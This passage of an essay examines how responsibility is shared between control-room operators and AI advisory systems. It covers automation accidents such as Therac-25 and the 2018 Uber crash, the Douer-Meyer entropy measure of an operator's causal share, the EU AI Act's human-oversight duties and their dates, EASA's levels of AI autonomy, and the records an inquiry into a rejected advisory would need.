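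Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, caused massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that these accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when months of investigation had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also could not have seen that the machine had malfunctioned.

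Within days of a self-driving Uber car killing a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault, and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's automatic braking had been switched off.

These cases suggest that the operator is most at risk of unfair blame soon after an accident, before anyone has examined the software. Elish chose them to illustrate the idea, so they do not show how often operators are unfairly blamed. Her argument is about public perceptions, mainly in the United States, and not legal liability. She does not deny that the operators made mistakes, or that automation has made flying much safer overall.

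### The case for a named decision-maker

Taking responsibility away from operators would create a different problem, because when many people have contributed to a system, each can blame the others. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) warn in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that giving operational decisions to AI in critical infrastructure blurs responsibility among designers, operators and owners. Elish accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable, because a machine cannot answer to society in a way that serves justice.

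A rule can make one person responsible for a joint decision. In American aviation law, the pilot in command "is directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to" the aircraft's operation. The crew knows before an emergency who will decide, so they don't have to negotiate during it. The named person also has a reason to check the automation's work, and investigators know whom to question first.

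Such a rule makes one person responsible for the decision, but it cannot give them what they need to decide well. The pilot rule gives the pilot authority as well as responsibility. A control-room operator also needs enough information and time, and the operator at 14:11 had too little time. Naming that operator as responsible would have made it clear whom to question, but it would not have made the decision safer.

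Elish objects that "human error" usually refers to the operator's error and not to errors by designers or managers. A rule of this kind is compatible with that objection, because a control room could also name, for example, whoever set the alert threshold, approved the latest software update or decided that one person could cover the night shift. Sharma and Pursiainen describe a "human-in-command" arrangement, in which people decide in advance on the AI's goals, its safety limits and when it should call for help. Those people could answer for the limits they chose, and the operator for decisions that the limits left open.

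### A measure of the operator's share

Douer and Meyer propose a way to put a number on causal responsibility. They ask how much uncertainty about the team's action remains for someone who knows everything the automation measured, concluded and recommended. The operator's responsibility is this remaining uncertainty as a share of the total:

*Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁, …, Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)*

*Z* is the action that the team carries out. *Y₁* to *Yₘ* are the automation's measurements, *Yₐ* is its analysis and *Yₛ* is the action it selects. The vertical bar means "given". *H* is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. To calculate it, multiply the probability *p* of each possible action by its logarithm to base 2, add up the results and reverse the sign:

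*H = −Σ p × log₂ p*

If the operator receives a single recommendation *Y* and then decides, the formula becomes *H(Z | Y) / H(Z)*. A score of 0 means the recommendation determines the action, and a score of 1 means the action is independent of it.

Suppose an assistant recommends switching half of the time and a change in generation the other half, and an operator follows 95% of each kind of recommendation. Someone who hasn't seen the recommendation cannot tell which action will follow, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. Someone who has seen it is left with

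*−(0.95 × log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 × log₂ 0.05) ≈ 0.29 bits*

The operator's score is therefore about 0.29. A colleague who has the same job, authority and assistant but follows 70% of the recommendations scores about 0.88, three times as much.

Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a simplified model of a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the final decision to an operator. They assumed a rational operator who has separate information and knows how good the automation is. When the automation was more than twice as sensitive as the operator in telling targets from other objects, the operator's score fell below 20%. When it was more than three times as sensitive, the score was close to zero, and the operator rarely had a good reason to overrule the automation.

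The score was higher when the operator and the automation weighed mistakes differently. With automation three times as sensitive as the operator, it was below 10% when both weighed mistakes in the same way. It rose to between 40% and 50% when their thresholds for calling something a target differed more than tenfold, because the operator then had reason to go against good advice. A power grid operator who cares much more about avoiding switching than the designers did could be in a similar position.

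Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop "can be misleading and futile". Their figures come from a model rather than observed operators, but the reasoning applies to control rooms. As an assistant improves, a sensible operator overrides it less and contributes less to the outcome, but their legal duty may stay the same.

In their model, it made no difference whether the operator had to approve an action or could only veto it, but Sharma and Pursiainen call this distinction crucial. The disagreement arises because the model ignores time and assumes the operator always makes a choice. If a busy operator leaves a recommendation unanswered, the action doesn't happen when approval is required but goes ahead when the operator can only veto it.

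### An operator who overrides at random

The measure counts everything that the assistant's output does not explain, including carelessness, as the operator's responsibility. The table applies it to invented operators who must choose the right one of two actions, each equally likely to be right. The assistant is wrong equally often whichever action it recommends.

| Operator's behaviour | Assistant right | Responsibility score | Right actions |
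|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every recommendation | 70% | 0 | 70% |
| Overrides 30% of recommendations at random | 70% | 0.88 | 58% |
| Overrides exactly the 30% that are wrong | 70% | 0.88 | 100% |
| Ignores the assistant and tosses a coin | 70% | 1 | 50% |
| Always does the opposite | 70% | 0 | 30% |
| Overrides exactly the 1% that are wrong | 99% | 0.08 | 100% |

The random overrider and the perfect checker have the same score, although the random overrider makes the results worse and the perfect checker prevents every error. The coin tosser has the highest possible score. An operator who always does the opposite of the recommendation scores zero, because anyone who sees the recommendation can predict the action. The operator in the last row scores close to zero, despite being the only protection against the assistant's mistakes.

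The measure describes how unpredictable the team's action is to someone who knows only what the assistant produced. It therefore cannot prove that an operator with a high score has meaningful control or that one with a low score is unnecessary. A control room that used the measure would also have to check whether overrides improved the results. It would have to account for faulty equipment as well, because the model assumes that only the assistant and the operator affect the action. If a switch sometimes failed to open, the formula would count those failures as part of the operator's contribution.

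The score is also an average over many decisions, so it cannot divide responsibility for one accident. Douer and Meyer describe an earlier method that can, the counterfactual pivotality model. It gives each person a responsibility of *1 / (N + 1)*, where *N* is the smallest number of changes to the situation that would have made that person's choice decisive. Suppose an action goes ahead unless both the operator and the supervisor object, and neither does. The operator could have stopped it only if the supervisor had also objected. That is one change, so the operator's responsibility is ½, and so is the supervisor's. If either of them could have stopped it alone, each would have a responsibility of 1.

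Douer and Meyer consider this method of limited use to designers because it looks back at a known set of actions. An accident inquiry also looks back at known actions, but to use the method it would first have to establish what would have happened if someone had chosen differently.

### When the EU counts an assistant as high-risk

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on the companies that make AI systems and the organisations that use them, with the strictest duties for systems it classes as high-risk. The critical infrastructure entry in Annex III, one of the Act's lists of high-risk systems, covers AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, according to a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. This includes power grids but not air traffic control, railways or chemical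 plants. AI in regulated aviation and rail products can still be high-risk under another part of the Act.

Only some assistants in a grid control room are safety components under the EU's AI Act. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) summarises draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026. Under the draft, a system qualifies only if it directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm and the authorities have designated the company using it as a critical entity. Software that detects anomalies in grid data to monitor stability or shutdown procedures would count, but software that forecasts demand to optimise the grid would not if other systems handle the core safety functions. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can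 interpret the Act authoritatively.

GridOptions falls somewhere between these examples because it only gives advice, but the advice is about keeping lines within their limits. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026 after the draft guidelines came out, does not fully settle such cases. Under the amended text, AI used solely for aspects of user assistance that are unrelated to safety is not a safety component, but AI whose failure would endanger health and safety always is.

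How dangerous an advisory tool's failure is depends partly on the operators. A wrong advisory does little harm if everyone simulates it first, but it can overload a line if someone acts on it at once. A company that assumed operators were careful might therefore conclude that its tool was not a safety component, and be wrong for some shifts.

### Duties of designers, employers and operators

For high-risk systems, the Act requires designers to make effective human oversight possible. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the people who oversee a system must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

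- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state

Employers have to make this oversight work. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisations must also follow the maker's instructions and monitor how the system performs. If they have reason to think it presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend it and inform the maker or distributor and the authorities. They must also report serious incidents, and tell workers and their representatives before introducing such a system at work.

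Neither article gives the individual operator a separate duty to catch the assistant's errors. That duty would have to come from elsewhere, such as an employment contract, a licence or the control room's operating rules. The articles also don't determine who must pay for damage. An inquiry still has reason to examine the employer's conduct as well as the operator's, because an employer who puts someone without training or authority in charge of oversight has breached its own duty under them.

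The Act only requires the maker of an AI system to enable people to remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, not to show that they resist it. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe responsibility for reducing over-reliance as asymmetric between makers and users of AI. A warning may not do much for people who misjudge their own awareness, as participants with the assistant seem to have done in the formaldehyde trial.

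Article 14 also sets no minimum time for an override, so a designer could argue that a working reject button was enough for the operator at 14:11. An injured party could reply that the article requires systems that people can oversee "effectively", and that two minutes were too short for that. The injured party's reading fits the article's purpose better, but a designer who wants certainty will have to measure how long operators need.

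### When the duties begin

As of December 2026, neither article applies yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Measures to support staff's understanding of AI | 2 February 2025, in a revised form since July 2026 |
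| High-risk duties for systems on the Annex III list, including grid safety components | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Unless it is intended for public authorities, a high-risk system already in service on the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. A private grid company that installs an assistant in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could therefore stay outside both articles. The provision doesn't address assistants that keep learning from their operators and could give very different advice after two years without anyone redesigning them.

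### Air traffic control

Aviation has its own safety law, so Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act do not apply directly to AI in regulated aviation products. When the European Commission makes rules for AI safety components in aviation, it must take the Act's design requirements into account, including Article 14. Article 26 is in a different section, so the duties of employers would have to come from aviation law.

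The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, classifies AI by how it works with people. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes four levels:

| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | Do not interact with it directly |
| 1 | Helps with information, analysis or decisions | Decide and act |
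| 2 | Makes decisions or takes actions automatically | Work with it and oversee it |
| 3 | Runs operations | Intervene little or not at all in real time |

Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* adds that EASA divides these levels further. Level 1B is help with decisions, Level 2A is cooperation and Level 2B is collaboration. At Level 3A the AI decides but people can override it. MAHALO's recommended turns would probably count as Level 1B. CODA's most active mode, in which the assistant takes over a task unless the controller vetoes it, looks like Level 2.

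These levels come from a plan and guidance, neither of which is binding. EASA published guidance on Levels 1 and 2 in March 2024. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a version that adds Level 3 and took comments until 12 August. EASA's detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, drafted in response to the AI Act's design requirements, have been a formal proposal since November 2025. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, a second proposal was to follow in 2026 and add the framework to the rules for each part of aviation.

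EASA's conference paper goes further than the AI Act by warning that placing a person in the loop "is not enough" and suggesting that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions. It also suggests asking who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation, but does not answer that question.

The paper proposes stricter checks on software tools when people rely on them more. A tool may need no formal approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it needs approval if people use the output in safety-related work without checking it. To apply this test to an assistant that issues advisories, a regulator would have to consider how operators behave, and should plan for the controller who checks no advisories even if another checks them all.

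### What an inquiry into an override would need

The AI Act requires organisations to keep the automatically generated logs they control from a high-risk system for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Six months could be too short. The Therac-25 accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, and by then an organisation that kept logs only for the minimum period would have deleted the early ones.

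A log of advisories and commands would also leave out much of what an inquiry has to know. If an operator rejected an advisory and an outage followed, fair investigators would need answers to questions like these:

| Question | Records that could answer it |
|---|---|
| What did the assistant know? | Software version, input data, sensor faults, stated uncertainty |
| What did the operator see, and when? | A replay of the screens, with the time of each alert and advisory |
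| Was there time to check the advice? | The deadline as people estimated it then, and how long each remedy would take |
| What else needed attention? | Alarms, telephone calls, other tasks, number of staff on shift |
| What was the operator allowed to do? | Operating rules, other options on the screen, people who had to agree |
| Why did the operator reject the advice? | Recorded calls, and a short explanation given soon afterwards |
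| What would the advice have done? | A saved state of the plant from which to simulate it |
| Was this override unusual? | Earlier advisories, both accepted and rejected, with their results |

Investigators would have to separate what people knew at the time from what became clear later. For example, it would be unfair to judge the Swiss operator by the fifteen-minute limit that investigators calculated afterwards, but they could reasonably ask the grid company why its own software had not calculated it.

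Simulating the rejected advice can make it look better than it was, because the simulator may lack the fact that led to the override, such as a crew at work in a substation. Investigators should therefore find out why the operator overrode the advice before they run the simulation, and add any missing facts to it.

Earlier decisions matter because a single bad outcome is weak evidence about an operator's judgement. Suppose an operator overrode 20 advisories in a year. Fifteen of the overrides worked out better than the advice would have, four made no difference and one caused an outage. An inquiry that examined only the outage might recommend that operators stop overriding advisories. That would have prevented the outage but also lost the 15 improvements, so it would be worthwhile only if the outage did more harm than the improvements did good.

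A control room that investigates overrides should also investigate cases in which operators accepted wrong advice. Otherwise, staff have a reason to follow the assistant whenever they are unsure, since they can point to its recommendation if something goes wrong.

The company that made the assistant may hold some of the evidence, such as the test results, the list of known weaknesses and the reasons for the alert threshold. A grid company could secure access to these in its contract before installing the software. It should also agree with its staff how it will use recordings and operators' explanations, because operators who expect punishment may give the safest reason instead of the true one.
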